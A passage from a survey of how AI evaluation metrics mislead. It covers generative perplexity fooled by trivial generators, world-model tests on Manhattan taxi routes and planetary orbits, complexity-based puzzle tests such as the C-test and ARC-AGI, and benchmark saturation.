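This improvement is odd, because lowering the temperature to 0.9 made the model's predictions of held-out text worse in all 15 cases that Amin and colleagues measured. Their explanation is that the model picks tokens filled in at the same step independently of each other. Suppose a gap should read "New York" 60% of the time and "Los Angeles" 40%. A model that has the right probabilities for each word but fills in both words at once writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" 48% of the time. If it uses 90% and 10% instead, these errors fall to 18%, even though its predictions get worse, with log loss rising from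 0.97 to 1.42 bits per word.

Text can also get a better perplexity score without being better. In the same study, a faster model called DiDi-Instruct had a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's in eight comparisons, but the judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven of them and equal in one. DiDi-Instruct often repeated sensible passages, which makes text easy to predict.

### Nonsense with good scores

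Franca and Tong built four generators that involve no training. One of them, Periodic-400, repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, so it produces the same 1,024 tokens every time. The output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". MAUVE, in the last column, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones, and its best score is 1.

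| Source | Generative perplexity | Entropy within a text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| CoBit-M, a diffusion model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

Repetition probably explains most of Periodic-400's score. If the scorer needed 11 bits for each of the first 400 tokens and nothing for the remaining 624, the average would be 4.3 bits per token, a perplexity of about 19.6.

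The entropy column is the usual safeguard. It measures how varied the tokens are within each text, so it would detect a generator that wrote "the the the" but not one that writes the same varied text every time. Jiang and colleagues replaced a collection of 512 different real passages with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage. Generative perplexity improved from 15.14 to 6.43, and entropy improved from 5.443 to 5.735. In another test, they mixed 205 texts that repeated themselves with 307 stitched together from unrelated passages. The mixture had almost the same average entropy as real text, and its perplexity was 25% lower.

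Two trained models also drifted in this direction. When Franca and Tong gave CoBit-M and ELF-B more steps to produce each text, the generative perplexity of their output fell below that of real text, but the output moved further from real writing on a measure of the distance between collections of texts. CoBit-M's texts became more alike, and ELF-B repeated more tokens within each text.

### What researchers use instead

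The mildest remedy is to report variety alongside generative perplexity, which has become common since 2025. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) plots perplexity against entropy. *RangeSWA* (2026) adds a count of repeated four-word sequences and, for one model, excludes results with an entropy below 5 when choosing the best.

Pynadath and colleagues found that small changes in temperature reversed the ranking of three models. They therefore run each model at many temperatures, plot perplexity against entropy, and compare the curves at equal entropy. This prevents a model from ranking first because of a lucky choice of temperature. But the method assumes that variety within a text tracks variety across texts, which is false for a generator that copies one passage.

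Adding a second score that grades texts one at a time can't close this gap. Amin and colleagues prove that for any two such scores, a generator that produces at most two different texts can achieve any optimal trade-off between them. A better judge doesn't help if it reads each text separately. Several 2026 papers therefore compare whole collections of texts. Amin and colleagues have a judge read eight texts together and sort them by content. Jiang and colleagues propose a statistic, Kernel Text Discrepancy, that compares generated texts with real ones.

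Franca and Tong recommend several measures, including ratings by a strong language model, two kinds of entropy, MAUVE, and a new measure based on compression. For the compression measure, they fit one compressor to real text and another to generated text, then count the extra bits per byte that each needs for text of the other kind. If a generator writes only about football, the compressor fitted to its output will do badly on real text about anything else. If it writes gibberish, the compressor fitted to real text will do badly on the gibberish. A generator can therefore no longer score well by copying one passage. Plaid scored 0.080 extra bits per byte and Periodic-400 scored 3.972.

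The new measures often disagree. On web text, four different generators each came first on at least one of them, and changing the model that represents the texts as numbers moved one generator from second place to ninth. Human ratings did not resolve the disagreement, because the nine raters compared only 35-word openings, which are too short to reveal much repetition, and rated two diffusion models above real text. The compression measure can also score nonsense almost as well as readable text. Mirror, another untrained generator, writes 512 random common tokens and then repeats them. It scored 0.479 extra bits, only slightly worse than the 0.456 of CoBit-M, which writes readable sentences.

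## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the right model

Nobody knows the full process that produces human writing, so researchers can only check a language model against benchmarks, which are also proxies. Street directions and planetary orbits are easier to study because researchers know the exact rules behind the data. In two experiments, Keyon Vafa and co-authors trained networks on such data and tested whether a network that predicted accurately also had a world model, meaning knowledge of those rules.

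### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned records of taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of directions. Each list gives a start, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them. The researchers trained Transformers to predict the next direction without giving them the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one from random walks.

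For all three models, the top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

But a model can make legal moves with very little information about the game. Suppose players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

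Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the models treated two routes to the same place alike. They call this test sequence compression, but it has nothing to do with file sizes. For two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination, they had the model continue the first route 30 times. They then checked whether the model also gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second route. It should, because the legal continuations depend only on where the taxi is. A single rejected turn counts as a failure.

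The random-walk model passed this same-place test about half the time, and the other two passed 10% of the time or less. When the researchers compared only the first turn of each continuation, the random-walk model scored 100%.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The model produced routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and a program traced each one along real streets for as long as it could. When the model made an illegal turn, the program added an imaginary street in that direction, choosing the street that allowed it to follow the most later turns. The map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and drew a map from those. It looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random mistakes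 in otherwise correct directions don't explain the model's map.

Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. A route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Same-place score | Valid rides, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
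| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such rides would have none. The model completed 69% of rides, so it seems to have failed on most rides with at least one detour.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

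Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies far beyond orbits:

force = G × m1 × m2 ÷ r²

where m1 and m2 are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers developed the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when its data leave several possibilities open.

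In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa illustrates the probe with a frog that moves along a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". A network first learns to predict these calls. The researchers then give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of calls, each paired with the label of the pad where the frog ended up. They repeat this with 100 different labellings and test each copy on new lists. If the network tracks the frog's position, it should give the same label to any two lists that end on the same pad, and often different labels to lists that end on different pads.

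With five pads, every network's top prediction was a legal move. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the Transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad consistently and 0.68 for distinguishing different pads. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The labels for the orbits were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar orbits.

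The researchers then asked for forces directly. They fine-tuned the network on true forces for 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, on five samples of its answers:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
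|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from the program's answers all five times.

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so these formulas don't show that the network calculates the cosine of a cosine. Getting a different formula for each sample suggests that the network's answers followed no simple law. A more serious objection is that a planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have worked out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning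 data, leaving only the effect of distance to be found. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

### Why the score could not choose

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. A network that fits an ellipse to past positions and a network that calculates forces would therefore make the same predictions and get the same score. Their answers would differ only if someone asked them for a force or added a large planet that pulled the others off their ellipses.

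Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, produced both kinds of network by changing how many past positions a Transformer could use. They then measured how much of the variation in each quantity a linear formula could recover from the network's internal activity:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% | Higher |
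| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% | Lower |

Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, and Newton's law then gives the next position. With 100 positions, the network could fit the whole ellipse, which made it less sensitive to small errors. So a developer who chose the network with the lower prediction error would have picked Kepler's approach over Newton's. Ellipses are correct for these data, so the choice is a mistake only if the developer wants the network to do more than predict such orbits.

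The taxi models show a different mechanism, in which a large error barely affects the score because the situations that reveal it are rare. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked at moments when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. These make up 0.1% of the random-walk training data but 5.4% of the rides between random pairs of intersections. Suppose a model wastes half its probability on illegal turns at these moments and is perfect otherwise. Each turn at these moments then takes one extra bit to encode, so the average loss rises by 0.001 bits per turn on the training data and by 0.054 on the random pairs. As in extremal Goodhart, the score is reliable only for the kinds of situations that are common in the training data.

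A network can also learn just enough to predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues took networks that predicted moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The networks often produced a board that had some pieces wrong but exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

### Accurate maps inside the networks

One reply is that the networks do contain accurate models and the tests miss them. This seems largely right for the random-walk taxi model. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's current location from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The model also uses this internal map to choose turns. When they changed the internal location to a different intersection next to the destination, the model chose the correct turn from there more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

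Most of the model's illegal turns come from errors in tracking its location. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long, unfamiliar rides, the signal for the true location weakens, and the model may produce a turn that is legal only at another intersection. When Beckmann's team strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

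This also changes the meaning of the same-place test. In 94 failed pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the model had located both routes correctly. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test therefore partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is. Vafa's team had concluded that their models were "very far from recovering" the street map, which now looks wrong for the random-walk model. But that model still fails on detours, and its share of legal turns on ordinary rides did little to predict those failures.

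For the model trained on shortest routes, the original conclusion is better supported. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the location for only 12.7% of intersections, whereas Vafa and colleagues had read the right intersection in 91% of cases with a similar method. These results are hard to reconcile. Part of the difference may be that Vafa and colleagues averaged over rides, which gives busy intersections the most weight, while Beckmann and colleagues counted every intersection once.

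The same dispute has arisen over orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damages the knowledge that the probe is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested two methods on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. The fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true ones. A linear formula fitted to the unchanged network's internal activity reached 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear formula applied to the raw positions. Symbolic regression on the force estimates from the unchanged network found a 1/r² term, plus a leftover term that does not belong in Newton's law. They also point out that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so fine-tuning favored discarding information that the network would need elsewhere.

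This is good evidence that the network contained approximate information about force, and it fits the roughly 90% that Liu and colleagues found for networks with a long context. It does not show that the network used this information to predict orbits, because nobody changed the network's internal representation of force to see whether the predictions changed. In practice, people adapt networks by fine-tuning them, so information that fine-tuning destroys is of limited use.

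The probe can also understate what a network has learned. In tests on Othello, a Transformer trained to predict moves scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when Vafa and colleagues then trained both to identify which player had more pieces on the board, the Transformer that had already learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the other.

### Larger models and more varied data

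Model size does not seem to be the main problem. Beckmann and colleagues trained a much narrower network on random walks, and it made illegal turns on 3.3% of rides, compared with 8.5% for the original model of 1.5 billion weights. Both had accurate internal maps, but the narrower one lost track of its position less often.

The evidence on large language models is thin. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle in a test, but when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often judged the same new clue differently depending on which set it had been given. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and most of the models' estimates of the other values were poor. However, the prompt did not identify the values as forces, so even a model that knew Newton's law would have had to guess that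 it applied. These models are also well behind current ones.

The argument that enough varied data would force a network to learn the right model has stronger support. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if, after every possible legal route, it allows all the legal turns and no others. Random walks cover far more of the possible routes than shortest paths do, and the model trained on them handled detours far better. That model also had more data, but quantity alone can't explain the result. A model of the same size trained on routes with simulated traffic, which contained 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes, did no better than the shortest-route model.

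Two networks trained on Othello games show a similar contrast. The one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on the same-place test and completed 97% of games when random legal moves replaced a tenth of its own. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and completed 5%. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain few examples of what happens after a bad one.

Longer training and a different objective can help too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the random-walk routes for six passes instead of one:

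| Training objective | Legal next turns | Same-place score | Valid rides with detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next direction | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several directions jointly (JTP) | 100% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next direction and the network's own next internal state (NextLat) | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

All three have a perfect score for legal turns, so that score can't separate them. The same-place score doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles detours either, because JTP scores half as high as ordinary training but handles detours slightly better. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports that changing the objective improved same-place scores, this time on the shortest-route data, though its detours affected only 1% of turns.

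When Teoh and colleagues applied NextLat to language models with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity on web text got slightly worse, from 10.52 to 10.88 in one version, while average benchmark accuracy rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, a gain too small to mean much. Still, someone choosing a training objective by perplexity would have rejected NextLat, even though it handled detours best in the taxi experiment.

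More data of the same kind would not have solved the orbit problem. The network had already been trained on 10 million solar systems with a wide range of masses and distances, but an ellipse fitted every orbit in them. Even the extra test with two similar masses produced only ellipses. To favour Newton's law, the training data would need cases where the law predicts something other than an ellipse, such as planets heavy enough to disturb each other's orbits.

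## ARC-AGI and other puzzle tests based on shortest programs

In the taxi and orbit experiments, researchers looked for a known rule inside a network that had only learned to predict. A puzzle can test for the rule more directly. The solver sees a few examples of the rule and has to continue them. If the rule is a computer program, the test's author can grade the puzzle's difficulty by the program's length before anyone has tried to solve it.

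### The C-test

Some psychologists describe intelligence as "the ability to deal with complexity". *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) draws the consequence that the hardest puzzles should be the most complex ones, so a formal measure of complexity would give a formal test of intelligence. The obvious measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. No procedure can calculate it in every case, because some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, solves this problem by counting running time as well:

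Kt = length of the program in bits + log2 (number of steps it runs)

for whichever program makes the total smallest. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 30. The total also measures how hard the program is to find, because a search that tries all programs, giving more time to shorter ones, needs about 2^30 steps at most.

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to grade the letter series in their C-test. They generated the series with programs in a very simple language and found the shortest program for each series by trying every program. They also rejected any series with two equally good continuations. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example of a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. The programs for these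 two rules are about equally long, so the test would have to show more letters.

People's results suggested that the grading worked. According to *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), people did worse on series with a higher Kt, and hardly anyone solved those with a difficulty of 8 or more. Their C-test results also correlated with their scores on ordinary IQ tests.

However, a computer can do well on such a test without insight, because it can run the 2^30 (about a billion) steps of the exhaustive search in seconds or minutes, which no person can do. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* reports the further criticism that the C-test is static, because the solver only looks at a finished series and never acts on anything.

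### A small program with a near-average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a student project that showed a simple program could do well on ordinary IQ tests. The program, about 960 lines of Perl, searched each question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify its type, then applied a rule for that type. For a number series, it checked a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount.

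| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Eysenck, eight tests | 95 to 112.5 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| Norwegian test | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all 12 | 96.27 |

The human average is about 100. But eight of the twelve tests came from one author, Hans Eysenck, and the program did well on them. If each of the five sources counted equally, the program's average would be about 83. Sanghi and Dowe also rewrote most of the questions in a form the program could read. When it could not handle a multiple-choice question with n options, such as one with pictures, they gave it 1/n of a point, the average score from guessing.

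The program could continue series and complete words, but it had no code for questions about directions, comparisons or the odd one out. In people, skill with number series correlates with many other abilities, so a short test can give some evidence of them. Sanghi and Dowe built the skill without those other abilities, so the correlation did not hold for their program, as happens in causal Goodhart.

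Not all psychologists heard of the result. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged computers to take a specially designed set of IQ tests and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the 2003 program had already done so.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

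François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy it with built-in knowledge or with more training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form, a system that reaches a given skill at a task scores

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

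All three quantities are shares of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share that the system started with, and experience is the share that it got from training. Generalisation difficulty is the share that is missing from the shortest program that fits the training examples. The full formula also weights tasks by importance and averages over different courses of training.

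Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits, and the shortest program that fits the training examples supplies 40 of them. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.6. Two systems learn to do the task equally well:

| | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67 |

System A is three times as intelligent by this measure, because it needed a third as much information.

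Chollet published the definition together with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, often three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving every shape down until it touches another. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right.

Several features were meant to make training for the test useless. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions should not help. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that young children have, such as counting and the idea that objects persist, so a system should gain little from having read a lot. Some puzzles are also secret. The organisation that now runs the tests accepts record scores only on puzzles outside the public set, according to its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Two people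 who tried the secret puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved. Hernández-Orallo objects that Chollet's formalism isn't used in the test, since people designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by how well other people did. Nobody calculates a system's priors or experience, which can't be done exactly because shortest programs are incomputable. A developer can therefore raise an ARC score by adding knowledge and training data, which Chollet's definition was supposed to correct for.

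### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

An ARC puzzle has a natural link to compression, because a solver who finds the rule can describe the grids much more briefly. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) gives the description lengths for one puzzle, counting each example ten times to make up for how few there are:

| | Rule | Input grids | Output grids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
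| Before finding the rule | 18 | 10,645 | 1,714 | 12,377 |
| After finding the rule | 127 | 1,711 | 0 | 1,839 |

Writing down the rule adds 109 to the length of the description but shortens the rest by over 10,000. The rule produces each output grid from its input grid, so the outputs need no further description, and the same rule also produces the missing answer.

CompressARC, the system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), uses this to solve puzzles. It starts with a single puzzle and a tiny, untrained network of about 76,000 weights, then adjusts the network to describe the puzzle's known grids in as few bits as possible. The network also produces a grid for the empty place, which is its answer. If the shortest description the network finds is the real rule, the answer is correct. CompressARC starts again with a new network for the next puzzle.

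CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. That is far below the human scores, but the network was trained on no other puzzles, and some puzzles gave it only two examples. The result is good evidence that compressing a few examples can uncover the rule behind them, but weaker evidence that compression alone is enough. Its creators call the network's design "heavily engineered", and whatever they built in about grids and colours counts as priors under Chollet's definition.

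Training on many puzzles instead of one helps a lot. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small Transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on all the public puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

### How quickly the scores rose

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after checking that at least two ordinary people had solved every puzzle. Chollet and colleagues reported that May that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. ARC Prize (2025) and its current results page show what happened next:

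| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced in March 2026, addresses the old complaint that such tests are static by using small games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything results in a low score. At its release, the leading models scored under 1%.

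A model's score on these games depends heavily on what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. In the adapted set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the developer's software condenses the history when it gets long. The scores below combine ARC Prize's own figures with those of Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

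| Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

(Another report puts Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard set-up.)

In July, OpenAI had argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that two settings in the standard set-up held back GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. The test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that only a common set-up makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

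Comparing scores from different set-ups exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored on the standard one with maximum reasoning.

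The adapted set-up seems better for comparing models with people, who remember their earlier moves without having to write them down. The standard set-up is better for comparing models with each other, but it partly tests how well they take notes.

### Methods aimed at the test, or a real ability?

One explanation for these scores is that people built systems specifically to beat the tests. Entrants in the annual ARC Prize contest clearly do this, writing programs that run offline on limited hardware. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model separately wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another copy inspected and revised their answers. Frieder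 also compressed the model to fit the hardware and trained it with reinforcement learning on records of its earlier attempts. He attributes the result to the combination of many such choices.

Even so, an entrant cannot tune a program to secret puzzles the way Hutter Prize winners tuned theirs to enwik9. Frieder's system did not train its weights on the test games either. It wrote down the rules it had confirmed or ruled out in each game, which is close to what the test is supposed to measure. Tuning to the public games may not even help. In a round-up of contest winners, ARC Prize (2026) mentions an entrant who found that results on those games did not predict leaderboard scores well.

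As with multiple-choice questions, a developer can also train a model for the test less directly, by writing thousands of similar puzzles and training the model on them. The secret puzzles are then no longer very new to the model, even though none has leaked. The results page gives some reason to suspect this for ARC-AGI-2, because a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on it but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the test software, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but whatever raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2's grids did not carry over to ARC-AGI-3's games.

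The evidence for a real ability is better for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. On the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. In its notes, Astra described each game as a short list of objects, positions and rules in its own notation, and it planned its moves from these notes. The software that raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% contains nothing about the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out.

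Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model looked impressive but that the key question was how robust its ability is. According to Faisal, ARC Prize sees the same skills in recent mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. That suggests the skills extend well beyond coloured grids, although a proof, like a puzzle, has fixed rules and a checkable answer.

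Ordinary work often has neither. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results by the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met it. The two best models on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, were almost level there but far apart at work:

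| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted | 100% | 97.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| Epoch's work tasks | 65% | 82% |

Only the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3 puts the two models in the same order as the work tasks, though a single pair could match by chance. Epoch's tasks also come from one organisation, and people judged the answers, so the 17 points do not precisely measure anything general. An index can also hide differences. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the previous versions of the two models scored 166 and 164 overall, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable ahead in software.

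In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons for such gaps: benchmark designers often measure progress against earlier AI instead of against people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the benchmark. The second applies most clearly to ARC. Its games follow fixed rules and have a definite end, whereas planning a research project requires someone to decide what a good result would be.

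The strongest models seem to have gained the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests, which is to work out the rules of a small closed world and act on them. This is less than general intelligence, and ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a model had general intelligence. It also differs from intelligence as Chollet defined it, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during a game but leaves out everything it learned in training. If that learning counted, Astra's result could be lower than CompressARC's.

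### How common saturation is

Saturation is now obvious on ARC-AGI-1, where ten entries on the results page share the same score of 98.5%. Akhtar and colleagues studied the problem across 60 widely used text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). Their index compares the gap between the top five models with the uncertainty in that gap. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

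saturation = e^(−R²), where R = gap ÷ standard error of the gap

| Gap | Saturation index | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | 0.0001 | Very low |
| 1 standard error | 0.37 | Moderate |
| Half a standard error | 0.78 | High |
| None | 1 | Very high |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated. A new benchmark can saturate quickly, as both recent ARC tests did. The sample also favours famous benchmarks, because Akhtar and colleagues needed up-to-date scores for many models. Developers have the most reason to train for famous benchmarks.

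The top five entries on ARC-AGI-2 score within 2 points of each other. With 120 puzzles, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so the test can no longer rank them. It still separates them from weaker models, many of which score below 65%. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Puzzles without a known best answer

A test based directly on shortest programs might last longer, because nobody can prove in general that a program is the shortest. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), a model's task is to write the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data exactly. A program that contains the data and prints it always works, but it doesn't compress the data. To do better, the model has to find a pattern and express it in code.

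The data included real audio, text and DNA, as well as sequences that the researchers generated with short programs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B did badly on both kinds. The researchers also trained smaller models on generated pairs of programs and sequences. These models compressed new generated sequences better than existing methods did, but this skill carried over poorly to real data.

Nobody seems to have published scores on this test for the leading models of late 2026. They write far better code than GPT-4o did, so the 2025 result is weak evidence of how they would score. Real recordings also contain a lot of noise that no short program can reproduce, so a model might find every meaningful pattern in a recording and still shorten it only a little, just as a better grasp of meaning saves few bits on enwik9.

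Hernández-Orallo's successor to the C-test, from October 2026, replaces the simple programming language with a language model. The "program" is now a hint in plain English. For example, one series begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, and a suitable hint is that these are the first letters of the chemical symbols. The difficulty of a puzzle is

−log2 (probability of the hint, given the series) + log2 (tokens needed to work out the answer)

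where the probability comes from a fixed model, mainly Qwen3-14B. A hint with a probability of one in a million that takes 1,024 tokens to apply gives a difficulty of about 30 bits. As in 1998, the test rejects ambiguous series. Someone who sees only H, H, L, B, B, C might think that the six letters simply repeat, so the solver has to see more.

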